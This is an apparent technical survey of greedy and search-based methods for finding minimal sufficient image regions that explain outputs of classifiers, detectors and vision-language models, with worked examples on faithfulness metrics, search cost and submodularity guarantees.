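# Greedy and search-based methods for finding minimal faithful explanations in vision-language models

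## What it means for a few image regions to explain a generated word

A vision-language model takes in an image and text and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question. The reply alone does not show which parts of the image it depended on. One way to find out is to cover part of the image, run the model again, and measure how likely the same word still is. A search-based method repeats this hundreds or thousands of times with different parts covered, and returns the few image regions that best account for the word. Researchers first developed this approach for image classifiers, which assign a single label to an image, and have since extended it to models that write whole sentences.

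### The probability of a word already written

The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. That probability depends on the image x, the prompt (the user's instruction) and the tokens already written, so for token number t it has the form

p(y_t | x, prompt, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

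*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses a photograph that a captioning model described as "A horse and carriage on a city street." To test how a region of the photograph affects the word "carriage", we can hide that region, give the model the altered photograph with the preceding words "A horse and", and read off the probability of "carriage" as the next word. The model does not have to generate a new caption. The word being explained does not have to come from the model's caption either, and *RISE* also shows a saliency map for "white", which the caption does not contain.

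Holding the earlier words fixed makes the comparison possible. Otherwise, the model might caption the altered picture "Two people waiting at a kerb", which has no position where "carriage" could be checked. But the fixed words "A horse and" make "carriage" fairly likely even when the picture is blank. The horse in the photograph also presumably helped to produce the word "horse", which then helped to produce "carriage". Hiding the animal afterwards does not undo this, because the word is still there, so the experiment explains only one step in generating the caption, not the caption as a whole.

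Some words take several tokens. EAGLE, the method of Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, adds up the probabilities of all the tokens under study, so it can explain a word or an entire sentence. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, use the probability of the answer's first token. In what follows, "carriage" counts as one token.

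### Regions, baselines and scores

Methods show or hide whole *regions* of an image because masking single pixels works poorly. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking them independently can change the model's output sharply for no good reason. Chen and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both use the SLICO algorithm to divide the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), typically 64.

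The *masking baseline* is what replaces a hidden region, such as black or a blurred copy of the original. A *query*, or forward pass, is one run of the model on one masked image, and the number of queries measures how much computation a search takes.

The *sufficiency score* of a set of regions is the probability of the target word when only those regions are visible (Chen and colleagues call it the insight score). The *necessity score* is one minus the probability of the word when those regions are hidden and everything else is visible. Computing their sum, the *two-sided score*, requires two queries per set.

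Suppose the photograph had only three regions: the cab of the carriage, its wheels and the horse. Eight queries then cover every combination of regions. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Regions in the set | Sufficiency | Necessity | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| horse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| wheels | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| cab | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
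| horse, wheels | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| cab, horse | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| cab, wheels | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| all three | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

The cab has high sufficiency and low necessity. It alone makes "carriage" likely, but hiding it has a limited effect because the horse and wheels together still bring the probability to 0.65. A method that used only one of the two scores would miss one of these facts.

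*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, rather than what looks plausible to people. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a picture "car" partly because of the road. Scoring the explanation against a box that a person drew around the car would count the road as an error, even though the road influenced the classifier. Likewise, a cobbled street belongs in a faithful explanation of the word "carriage" if the model relied on it to generate that word.

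### Minimal is not the same as minimum

Here, a set of regions is good enough if it alone gives "carriage" a probability of at least 0.5. The cab qualifies, and so do the horse and wheels together, though neither of those two does separately. Both sets are *minimal*, meaning that removing anything from them leaves a set that is not good enough. Only the cab is *minimum*, meaning that no smaller set is good enough. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call these properties subset-minimal and cardinally minimal, and point out that every cardinally minimal set is subset-minimal but not vice versa.

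The removal algorithm in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) looks for a minimal set by starting with all the features, going through them once in an arbitrary order, and dropping each one whose absence leaves the remaining set sufficient. The result can depend on the order. On the three-region photograph, the algorithm leaves only the cab if it tries to remove the horse first and then the wheels, but it leaves both the horse and the wheels if it starts with the cab. For a model that needed any 32 of 64 regions, but no fewer, there would be about 1.8 × 10^18 minimal sets that the algorithm could return.

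The procedure also assumes that showing more of the image never makes the word less likely. The algorithm's original setting guarantees this, because a sufficient set there must fix the prediction whatever the other features are. Masking does not guarantee it, and Chen and colleagues note that the probability can rise and then fall as more regions are shown. Suppose the cab alone gives 0.6, the cab with either half of a shop awning gives 0.4 because half an awning looks like something else, and the cab with the whole awning gives 0.6 again. No single region can be removed from the set of the cab and two awning halves without the probability dropping below 0.5, yet the cab alone is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues make the general point that without this monotonicity, passing the one-at-a-time test does not prove a set minimal.

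Proving that a set is minimal requires checking every smaller set inside it. That takes 63 queries for six regions, which is feasible, but over a million for twenty. Proving that a six-region set is the minimum would require ruling out all 8,303,633 sets of five or fewer regions among the 64. A search with a limited budget normally certifies neither property. Gu and colleagues state that the mask their method returns, the best one seen within the budget, is "empirical rather than certified".

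### Orderings, top-k masks and the two curves

Searches return either an *ordering* or a *top-k mask*. An ordering ranks all the regions, and its first k regions form a *prefix*, so one ordering gives an explanation of every size. A top-k mask is a set of exactly k regions, with no ranking of the rest. Each prefix contains all the shorter ones, which limits the explanations one ordering can give. In the table, the most sufficient single region is the cab and the most sufficient pair is the cab and wheels, so one ordering can have both as prefixes. If the entry for horse and wheels were 0.85 instead of 0.65, the best pair would no longer contain the cab, and no ordering could have both as prefixes.

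Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests for scoring an ordering of regions, and both remain standard. The insertion test starts from an empty canvas, adds regions one by one in ranked order, and plots the word's probability against the fraction of the image revealed. The area under that curve is the *insertion AUC*, and higher is better. The deletion test starts from the full image and removes regions in the same order. A lower area, the *deletion AUC*, is better because hiding the important regions first should make the probability drop quickly.

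For the ordering cab, wheels, horse, the insertion curve runs through 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. Joining the points with straight lines, so that the two end values count half, gives

insertion AUC = (0.05 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.45) / 3 ≈ 0.63.

Deletion in the same order passes through 0.90 (everything visible), 0.65 (horse and wheels), 0.20 (horse) and 0.10 (nothing), so

deletion AUC = (0.45 + 0.65 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.45.

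The opposite ordering (horse, wheels, cab) scores 0.45 on insertion and 0.63 on deletion. The scores swap because, with the same baseline for both tests, deleting regions in some order produces the same masked images as inserting them in the reverse order.

In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) interpret a deletion AUC of 0.27 for an albatross image as meaning that roughly 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognising the bird. This reading suits a curve that falls from near one to near zero, but it suits captions less well because the earlier words can keep the curve well above zero even after the whole image is removed. In the invented example, no removal order could bring the deletion AUC below 0.23, even if the first removal took away all the visual evidence.

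The baseline also changes the result. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a model may classify an oval patch of image on a plain canvas as "balloon", so for insertion they start from a blurred copy, which softens the edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Hama and colleagues treat the baseline as a choice that depends on what the investigator wants to know, and they cite Gomez and co-workers' objection that the masked images look like nothing in the model's training data. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, prefer deletion for the related reason that it starts close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts far from it. They also observe that maps covering more of the image score better on insertion and sharp maps score better on deletion, so a method can lead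 on one test and trail on the other because of how spread out its maps are.

Each point on the insertion curve is the sufficiency score of a prefix of the region ranking. This affects nearly every result in this field, because when a search picks regions to raise sufficiency, a high insertion AUC mostly shows that it optimizes its objective well. That is an achievement when the search is hard, but it does not by itself show that the explanation is faithful.

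### How large the search is

Each of 64 regions is either visible or hidden, which gives 2^64 subsets, about 1.8 × 10^19. Of these, 74,974,368 contain exactly six regions. Chen and colleagues report taking about 436 seconds to explain a caption word with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Their search scores 2,080 sets at two queries each, so each query takes about a tenth of a second. At that speed, testing every set of six for sufficiency alone would take about three months for one caption word.

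Even a cleverer search cannot avoid this if the score can be any function of the chosen regions. For example, a score could be 0.1 for every set of fewer than six regions, 0.9 for every set of more than six, and 0.1 for every set of exactly six except one, which scores 0.9. Querying smaller or larger sets doesn't help find that one set, because their scores would be the same whichever six regions it contained. Querying a wrong set of six rules out only that set. A search therefore needs nearly 75 million queries in the worst case, and about half as many on average if the good set is chosen at random. With 4,160 queries, the number used by the search just timed, it would find the good set about once in 18,000 attempts.

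This score is even well behaved in one respect, as adding a region never lowers it. And almost any seven regions form a minimal set, which a search can find at once. Only the minimum set is out of reach. (Bassan and colleagues, among others, have formal hardness results for neural networks as well.)

So every practical method assumes that real scores have some structure that this one lacks. It may assume that a region's value on its own gives some indication of its value alongside other regions, or that the score is submodular, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Or it may assume only that good sets are common. Gu and colleagues calculate that if one mask in a hundred comes close to the best, 160 random tries will hit such a mask 80% of the time. The one-in-a-hundred figure is an assumption, and only experiments can show how far it holds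 for photographs and captions.

Three questions therefore apply to any of these searches: how it works and what structure it relies on, how many queries it needs, and whether a greedy search misses combinations of regions that would explain the word better. A greedy search adds the single best region at each step and never removes one.

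## Searches for small sufficient regions in image classifiers, up to 2023

### Removing features from the full input

An early search by Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, starts with the complete input and hides features one at a time, the reverse of greedy addition. The goal is to find a *sufficient input subset*, a small set of features that keeps the model's score at or above a chosen threshold while everything else is hidden. The method replaces each hidden feature with its average value over the data, because zeros disturbed the predictions more.

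At each step, the algorithm tests the effect of hiding each visible feature, then hides the one whose loss leaves the score highest. It records the order and continues until every feature is hidden. Then it restores features in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The restored features are the first subset. The algorithm sets them aside and repeats the procedure on the remaining features until those can no longer reach the threshold.

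On the invented carriage photograph, with a threshold of 0.5, the search first hides the horse, because the cab and wheels still give 0.80. It then hides the wheels and finally the cab. Bringing back the cab gives 0.60, so the cab is the first subset. The horse and wheels give 0.65, so a second round starts and returns that pair, which is the only other minimal set.

The algorithm hides every feature before it chooses a subset, because the score can fall below the threshold and later recover, as it did in the shop awning example. The chosen subset passes the one-at-a-time test for minimality because the next step removed the least damaging feature and still took the score below the threshold, so removing any other single feature would have done the same. As in the awning example, passing this test does not prove that the subset is minimal.

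With 64 regions, finding the first subset takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 queries. The total number of queries grows with the square of the number of features and linearly with the number of subsets found. The queries within one step can run in parallel.

Carter and colleagues prefer backward removal because it handles interactions between regions better. Suppose two regions raise the classifier's score a lot, but only when both are visible. In a forward search, adding either one alone gives no gain, so the search may pass over both. A backward search starts with both visible, and hiding either one causes a large drop, so it keeps them.

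Backward removal has the opposite weakness and can miss a smaller sufficient set when regions are redundant. In the variant of the carriage table where the horse and wheels together give 0.85, the backward search hides the cab first because the score stays high without it, so its first subset is the horse and wheels. A forward search would pick the cab immediately and stop at one region, but it would miss the best pair because it never removes the cab. Neither direction is better for every score, and Carter and colleagues say that assumptions such as submodularity do not suit learned models. They do prove that their method finds the right sets for some simple functions, including any increasing function of a weighted sum.

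The experiments covered beer reviews, DNA sequences and handwritten digits, but no photographs. The DNA results could be checked independently, because biologists know many of the short patterns to which particular proteins bind. Across 422 datasets, the subsets matched these patterns more closely than explanations from competing methods did. This supports the method to the extent that the networks had learned the real patterns, which is plausible given their accuracy. On the digits, the subsets found for one network were usually not sufficient for another network of similar accuracy, so the explanations depended on the model as well as the image.

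### Beam search and the number of explanations

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, asked how many separate sets of regions could each support the same classification. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, used VGGNet, a convolutional network, as the classifier, and hid patches by replacing them with black pixels. A set of patches counted as a *minimal sufficient explanation* if showing only those patches kept the classifier's confidence in the predicted class at 90% or more of its value on the full image, and if removing any one patch lowered the confidence below that level.

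Their main algorithm is a *beam search*, which keeps several partial sets alive instead of one:

1. A saliency map, computed beforehand, gives each patch a weight. The w patches with the highest weights become w separate starting sets.
2. The search extends each set in 15 ways, adding in turn each of the 15 highest-weighted patches that it does not yet contain.
3. It runs the classifier on all the extended sets and keeps the w with the highest scores.
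4. It repeats the last two steps until the sets satisfy the definition.

A beam of width two would solve the variant of the carriage example on which forward greedy search fails. After one round it keeps the cab (0.60) and the wheels (0.30). Adding the horse to the wheels raises the score to 0.85, higher than any pair containing the cab. A beam can still lose a good combination if every patch in it scores too low in the early rounds. In this version the saliency map also limits what the search can find, because a patch with a low weight may never become a candidate.

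The wider search requires more queries. At width 15, each round needs up to 225 queries, so growing the sets from one patch to ten takes up to about 2,000. A forward greedy search that rescored every remaining patch at each step would need 445 queries to choose ten patches. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 28 seconds per image at width 15 and 11 seconds at width 3.

The beam search found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture, for about 80% of the images. The top ten patches from the heatmaps of Grad-CAM or I-GOS, two gradient-based methods, were sufficient for only about 50%. Checking combinations of patches therefore finds smaller sufficient sets than picking the top patches from a heatmap. However, the comparison favours the beam search, because it looks specifically for sets that pass this test.

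The paper's evidence on the number of explanations is less clear than its title suggests. It reports an average of 1.87 sets of patches per image when sets cannot overlap, and 4.51 when two sets may share one patch. But in its breakdown by image, the widest search found only one non-overlapping set for 79% of images, two for 15%, three for 2% and four for 1%. These figures cannot describe the same count as the 1.87 average, because the remaining 3% of images would have to average more than 20 sets each, and the reported variance of about one rules that out.

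The breakdown supports the more modest conclusion that nearly a fifth of the images had at least two non-overlapping sufficient sets. Even this figure depends on the search. A beam of width three found two such sets for only 11% of images, and an exhaustive search over the ten highest-weighted patches found them for 9%, so an even wider search might find more. The masking baseline also affected the results, since smaller sets were sufficient with a blurred background than with a black one.

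For such images, a method that returns one set has to choose among several sufficient sets, and the model's behaviour does not determine which. Two methods could therefore highlight different parts of the same photograph, both of them sufficient. Having several sufficient sets also explains low necessity scores like the cab's. If showing more of the image never lowers the model's score, hiding a set can change the decision only if that set contains at least one region from every sufficient set. The smallest sufficient set may therefore score badly on necessity, and a search that maximises the two-sided score will tend to return a larger set.

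To show several sets at once, Shitole and colleagues draw a *structured attention graph*. It starts with up to three sufficient sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, the graph shows what remains after deleting one patch, along with the classifier's new confidence, and this repeats until the confidence drops below 40%. In one example, VGGNet misclassified a seashore as a shopping cart because of a fence. The fence alone gave 52% confidence, and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%, but the reflection alone was not enough.

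Sixty students then predicted which of two partly covered versions of an image the classifier would score higher. Those who saw the graphs answered an average of 8.6 out of ten questions correctly, against 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary by the same group, puts the improvement at 57% to 86% and reports that neither heatmap changed accuracy significantly compared with no explanation. In a follow-up with 40 more students, showing only the sufficient sets, without the graph of deletions, led to significantly lower scores than the full display. So some of the benefit came from seeing how the score changed as patches were removed.

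### Ranking regions by causal responsibility

In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) reached a similar definition from the theory of causation. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classification when a single background colour covers everything else, and note that one image can have several explanations. The method was later named ReX.

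ReX ranks pixels by *responsibility*. Hiding the cab of the carriage does not change the decision at a threshold of 0.5, but hiding it after the horse does, because the wheels alone give 0.30. The cab is therefore a cause, with the horse as its "witness". In general, a region's witness is a set of other regions that can be hidden, wholly or in part, without changing the classification, but whose removal makes the region itself decisive. If the smallest witness contains k regions, the responsibility is

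r = 1 / (k + 1).

A region that changes the classification by itself has responsibility 1, and one that never becomes decisive has responsibility 0. The cab has responsibility 1/2.

Computing responsibility for every pixel is intractable, so the algorithm works from coarse to fine. It divides the image into four parts, tries all 16 ways of showing and hiding them, and calculates each part's responsibility. It then divides the parts with responsibility above zero and repeats the calculation inside them. An object in the centre of the image can make all four parts look equally responsible, so the algorithm averages the results over several random partitions. Finally, it adds pixels in order of responsibility until the original classification returns.

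This final stage is greedy, but it follows a fixed ranking without rescoring the remaining pixels after each addition. In the carriage photograph, the horse and the wheels also have responsibility 1/2, so they tie with the cab, even though only the cab is sufficient alone. If the horse came first and the cab second, the procedure would stop at 0.70 with both, and the horse would be unnecessary. Averaging over partitions should break many ties in practice, but the ranking does not guarantee a minimal set.

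The coarse-to-fine step also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible larger parts. Chockler and colleagues say this can fail in theory but held in their experiments. They designed the method for partly hidden objects, whose visible pieces may be far apart, and tested it on photographs in which they had covered part of the object. A correct explanation of these photographs should avoid the covering, so explanations can be checked without relying on the classifier's score.

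The group extended the search to several explanations per image in *Multiple Different Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023). The more theoretical *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) cites that paper. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) incorporates part of the 2021 work on occluded images.

### What the hardness theorems assume

These searches are all approximate. Two theoretical papers are usually cited to explain why, but they concern a stricter notion of sufficiency than the searches use.

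Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. A *sufficient reason* is a set of input features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. For neural networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), even checking whether a given set is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which places it above NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to verify. It is harder because the search must choose a set of features and then rule out every setting of the remaining features that would change the output.

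Both are worst-case results about neural networks as a class, so they do not prove that any particular photograph is hard to explain. The difficulty also depends on the type of model. For a network with no hidden layer, ranking the features by importance and checking the top k is enough, because the features do not interact. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees.

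*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the guarantee by filling in the hidden features uniformly at random and requiring the decision to stay the same with probability at least δ. Setting δ = 1 recovers the any-value definition. For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether some set of at most k features meets this requirement is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines a search with a hard counting problem.

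Estimating the probability by sampling makes the counting easier, but searching for a small set is still hard. With d features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1, unless P = NP. Keeping all d features already gives a set within a factor d of the smallest, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result in the worst case.

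Wäldchen and colleagues also explain that the any-value definition suits images badly because a small adversarial patch (a pattern designed to mislead a classifier) can change the decision from almost anywhere in a picture. To rule out every such patch, a sufficient reason would have to cover most of the image, even if the object is small. *Hard to Explain* (2024) examines a different restriction, which counts only inputs from the data distribution. The any-value definition is still used, for instance in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025).

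A search with a single masking baseline, such as black, has a much weaker requirement because it tests only one way of filling the rest of the image. Any set that works for every filling also works for black, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the classifier might label the cab "carriage" on a black canvas but not on a picture of a fire engine.

The difference remains even if the 64 regions of the original image can only be shown or hidden. Under the any-value definition, a set of six regions must preserve the decision in all 2^58 combinations of showing and hiding the other 58. The baseline test covers only the combination in which all 58 are hidden. The two tests agree if showing more regions never hurts the prediction. If showing half a shop awning lowers the probability of "carriage" enough to change the decision, the cab fails the any-value test even though it passes the baseline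 test.

The baseline therefore reduces checking a set to one query, but finding the smallest set is still hard. Each region can be treated as a binary feature that is off when the region is blank and on when it is visible. If the classifier rejects the blank picture, the smallest sufficient set is the fewest regions that must be turned on to change its answer. This has the same form as the minimum-change problem that Barceló and colleagues prove NP-complete for neural networks. Such problems are easier than Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems but, as far as anyone knows, still intractable in the worst case.

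### Averaging random masks or optimising a soft one

RISE and iGOS++ avoid searching through subsets, and later papers use both as baselines for comparison.

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, generates thousands of random masks, then runs the model on the image under each one. Each mask starts as a coarse grid whose cells are randomly on or off. RISE enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. A pixel's importance is the average score of the masked images, weighted by how visible the pixel is in each. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and all the queries can run in parallel because no mask depends on an earlier score.

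Averaging over all eight combinations in the original carriage table gives the cab 0.75, the wheels 0.66 and the horse 0.61. In the variant where the horse and wheels form the best pair, with a joint score of 0.85, the cab averages 0.75, the wheels 0.71 and the horse 0.66. The top two regions are still the cab and wheels, whose joint score is 0.80. More masks would make these averages more precise but would not change the top two, because RISE measures how useful each region is on average and does not compare combinations of regions.

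iGOS++ instead adjusts one mask repeatedly, using gradients. Each cell of the mask has a value between 0 and 1, which sets the blend of original and baseline at that place. The objective rewards a high score when the model sees only the selected areas and a low score when they are missing, with penalties for masks that are large or ragged. The earlier I-GOS optimised only for removal.

An ordinary gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the current image, which can be a poor guide to the effect of hiding a whole region. iGOS++ therefore accumulates gradients along a path of images leading to the baseline, which is why *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups it with path-integral methods. It can adjust the entire mask at once, but it needs the model's gradients, so it can't be used on models that only return scores. Its output is a soft mask, so comparing it with a subset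 search requires ranking the cells or applying a threshold. The model may then score the image with whole regions shown or hidden differently from the blended image used in the optimisation. Researchers later adapted iGOS++ to generated text.

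## Greedy region selection for classifiers and detectors, 2024 to early 2025

Plain greedy addition is simpler than the earlier searches, which removed regions one at a time, tracked several sets at once, or followed a ranking computed beforehand. Ruoyu Chen of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who later led the work on EAGLE, led a series of papers based on it. The first, *LESS IS MORE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used greedy search to explain networks that recognise faces and bird species. They call the method SMDL-Attribution in their code release.

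### Building the regions and scoring them

SMDL-Attribution needs a saliency map from another method. It divides the image into a grid of patches, ranks the patches by saliency, and groups them in that order into regions of equal size. For bird photographs, the grid has 100 patches and each region holds four. Patches in the same region can be far apart in the image. The search can reorder the regions but can't split them. The method replaces hidden parts of the image with black.

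The score of a set of regions is the sum of four terms with equal weights:

- *Consistency* is the cosine similarity between the network's features for the visible regions and a target vector. For birds, the target is the classifier's weight vector for the class. For faces, it is the feature vector of the whole photograph.
- *Collaboration* is one minus the same similarity, computed with the selected regions hidden and the rest visible.
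- *Confidence* comes from a second network, trained to estimate its own uncertainty. With K classes and evidence e_c for class c, it equals 1 − K / Σ(e_c + 1).
- *Effectiveness* measures variety. For each selected region, it takes the distance between that region's features and those of the most similar other region in the set, then adds up these distances.

Consistency and collaboration correspond to sufficiency and necessity, but use similarity instead of probability. Confidence and effectiveness do not depend on the target class.

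The search first scores each region by itself and keeps the best. It then repeatedly adds the region that scores highest together with those already kept, until it has ranked them all. On the carriage photograph, with the two-sided score, it first picks the cab (0.95). It adds the wheels next because the cab and wheels score 1.60 together, while the cab and horse score 1.40, which leaves the horse for last.

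### The cost of a ranking

With n regions, the first step scores n sets, the second n − 1, and the last only one. A complete ranking therefore takes

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1) / 2

evaluations. A search that stops after k regions leaves out the later steps and needs kn − k(k − 1)/2. A two-sided score needs two queries per evaluation, so the number of queries is twice as large.

| Regions | Sets scored for a full ranking | Queries for a full ranking | Queries for the first six regions |
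|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,275 | 2,550 | 570 |
| 64 | 2,080 | 4,160 | 738 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10,100 | 1,170 |

Doubling the number of regions takes about four times as much computation for a full ranking, but only about twice as much for finding the first six. Most of the computation in a full ranking is therefore spent ordering regions that a short explanation would leave out. However, the insertion and deletion tests require the full ranking, as does a heatmap of the whole image.

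As with backward removal, only the queries within one step can run in parallel. SMDL-Attribution also runs its uncertainty network on every set, which adds a third forward pass per evaluation.

### How much the starting map contributes

Chen and colleagues compared several saliency methods with and without their search. The strongest was HSIC-Attribution, from *Making Sense of Dependence*, which measures how strongly the output depends on each patch across many random masks. On 600 correctly classified bird photographs, adding the search raised its insertion AUC from 0.684 to 0.726 and lowered its deletion AUC from 0.065 to 0.061. Insertion gains were smaller on two face datasets, and on one the score rose only from 0.669 to 0.671. On the other, Celeb-A, deletion AUC improved more than on the birds, from 0.115 to 0.105. The search helped weaker saliency methods more. Grad-CAM's insertion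 AUC on Celeb-A rose from 0.37 to 0.49, still well below HSIC-Attribution without the search.

The search did much worse without a starting map. Chen and colleagues also ran it on grids of 49, 100 and 196 patches, treating each patch as a region. On both birds and faces, every grid run had a worse deletion AUC than the HSIC-Attribution map alone. Insertion AUC was also worse in five of the six runs; the exception was birds with 49 patches (0.690, against 0.684 for the map). For correctly classified images, the method therefore worked mainly by refining a good map.

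The experiments with individual terms support this reading for faces. Effectiveness alone reached an insertion AUC of 0.56 on Celeb-A, close to the full score's 0.58, although it does not depend on whose face the network recognised. Consistency alone reached 0.23. Effectiveness probably did so well because the regions already came from the HSIC-Attribution map. On birds, consistency and collaboration, the two terms that resemble sufficiency and necessity, together reached 0.718, compared with 0.726 for the full score, so they accounted for nearly all of the performance.

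The search had a clearer advantage on misclassified images. Chen and colleagues took 400 misclassified bird photographs, set the correct species as the target, and recorded the highest confidence in that species that any prefix of the region ranking produced. This averaged 0.25 for HSIC-Attribution, 0.45 for the search using HSIC-Attribution's map, and 0.52 for the search on a plain grid of 100 patches. They interpret the regions outside the best prefix, such as a dark background, as the cause of the error.

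That interpretation goes further than the result supports, because the search looks for any combination of patches that makes the network favour the correct species. A masked image can trigger a class for odd reasons, as happened with RISE when an oval patch looked like a balloon. Running the same search for a species that is not in the picture would show how much confidence the search can produce without real evidence.

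### Submodularity and the 1 − 1/e guarantee

A greedy search never revises its choices, so it would be useful to know how far its result can fall short of the best set. A classical theorem gives an answer for scores with two properties. Let F be the score, A any set of regions, B a larger set containing A, and r a region outside B. The score is *submodular* if

F(A ∪ {r}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {r}) − F(B),

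so that r never adds more to the larger set than to the smaller one. It is *monotone* if adding a region never lowers it. (Chen and colleagues include monotonicity in their definition of submodular, but most authors keep the two apart.)

Suppose O is the best possible set of k regions and S is what the greedy search has selected so far. By monotonicity, F(O) is at most F(S ∪ O). Now add the regions of O to S one at a time. By submodularity, each adds no more than it would if it were added to S directly, and that is no more than g, the gain from the region that the greedy search picks next. There are at most k such regions, so

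F(O) − F(S) ≤ k · g.

The next greedy step therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap between its current score and the best one. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is always below 1/e, or about 0.37. If the empty set's score is not negative, it follows that

F(greedy set) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · F(O) ≈ 0.63 · F(O).

For six regions, the bound is slightly better, about 67%. The bound applies to every prefix of a greedy ranking, since the first k choices are the same however long the search continues. It limits only how much of the score F the search can miss, so a badly chosen F still gives a bad explanation.

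The argument fails when regions together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. If a pair raises the score only when both regions are visible, g can be zero while the gap is large. In the carriage table, a milder case, the horse adds 0.20 to the two-sided score by itself but 0.45 once the cab is visible. The score in that table is therefore not submodular, even though the greedy search happens to find the best pair. A proof from June 2026 shows that two-sided scores are not submodular in general.

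Chen and colleagues claimed in 2024 that their four-term score was monotone and submodular, and that the 63% guarantee therefore applied. Their lemmas assume that the added region "is contributing to model interpretation", which comes close to assuming monotonicity. The proof also assumes that each region is so small that the network responds to it almost linearly. A region's gain in consistency, collaboration or confidence is then roughly the same for a small set as for a larger one. But submodularity requires the gain for the small set to be at least as large, which rough equality does not establish. The regions' effects also cannot all be negligible, because adding all 25 regions of a bird photograph turns a black canvas into a recognisable bird.

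A simpler counterexample shows that the effectiveness score is neither monotone nor submodular. If the features of two regions are a distance of 1 apart, each region is 1 from its nearest neighbour, and the score, which sums these distances, is 2. Adding an exact copy of the first region violates monotonicity by lowering the score to 1, because the region and its copy are at distance zero from each other. Adding a second copy leaves the score at 1, so the marginal gain rises from −1 to 0, which violates submodularity. The lemmas' assumption might rule out such copies, but the theorem requires both properties to hold for every set that its proof uses, whether or not the regions in it are helpful.

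### Visual Precision Search for object detectors

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, adapted the greedy method to explain a single detection. They dropped the starting saliency map and divided the image into 100 superpixels with SLICO. They also dropped the confidence and effectiveness terms, leaving only a sufficiency term and a necessity term.

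The sufficiency term, which they call the clue score, compares every box that the detector returns for the visible regions with the box under study. It multiplies the overlap between the two boxes by the detector's confidence in the target class, and takes the highest product:

clue(S) = max over boxes of (overlap × confidence).

Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The collaboration score is one minus the same quantity with S hidden, and the search maximises the sum. Boxes with very low confidence also count, because otherwise many early candidates would score exactly zero and the search would have no basis for choosing between them.

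The main test used Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in text. On correctly detected objects from the MS COCO dataset, Visual Precision Search reached an insertion AUC of 0.546, against 0.441 for D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors. Deletion improved only from 0.040 to 0.038. Deletion improved more for Florence-2, a multimodal language model that writes out box coordinates as text, falling from 0.097 to 0.048, while insertion rose from 0.748 to 0.776. The abstract reports "faithfulness gains" of 23.7% for Grounding DINO, measured by insertion, and 50.7% for Florence-2, measured by deletion.

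Florence-2 gives no confidence scores for its boxes, so the search had to rely on overlap alone. Later work on generated text could use token probabilities instead.

An experiment with Grounding DINO on MS COCO shows how closely the tests follow the objective:

| Score that the search maximised | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration only | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| Clue only | 0.537 | 0.080 |
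| Both | 0.546 | 0.038 |

Searching only for necessary regions gives good deletion scores but poor insertion scores, and searching only for sufficient regions does the opposite, as expected from how the two curves are built. The combined search does well on both because it optimises both.

The clue-only search picks the region that most raises sufficiency at every step, yet the combined search ends up with a slightly higher insertion curve. Choosing greedily for sufficiency therefore did not produce the best available ordering for sufficiency, even on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that collaboration guides the first few steps, when it can pick out subtle but important regions. This is plausible because a few isolated superpixels may barely trigger the detector, while hiding them from an otherwise complete image can have a visible effect.

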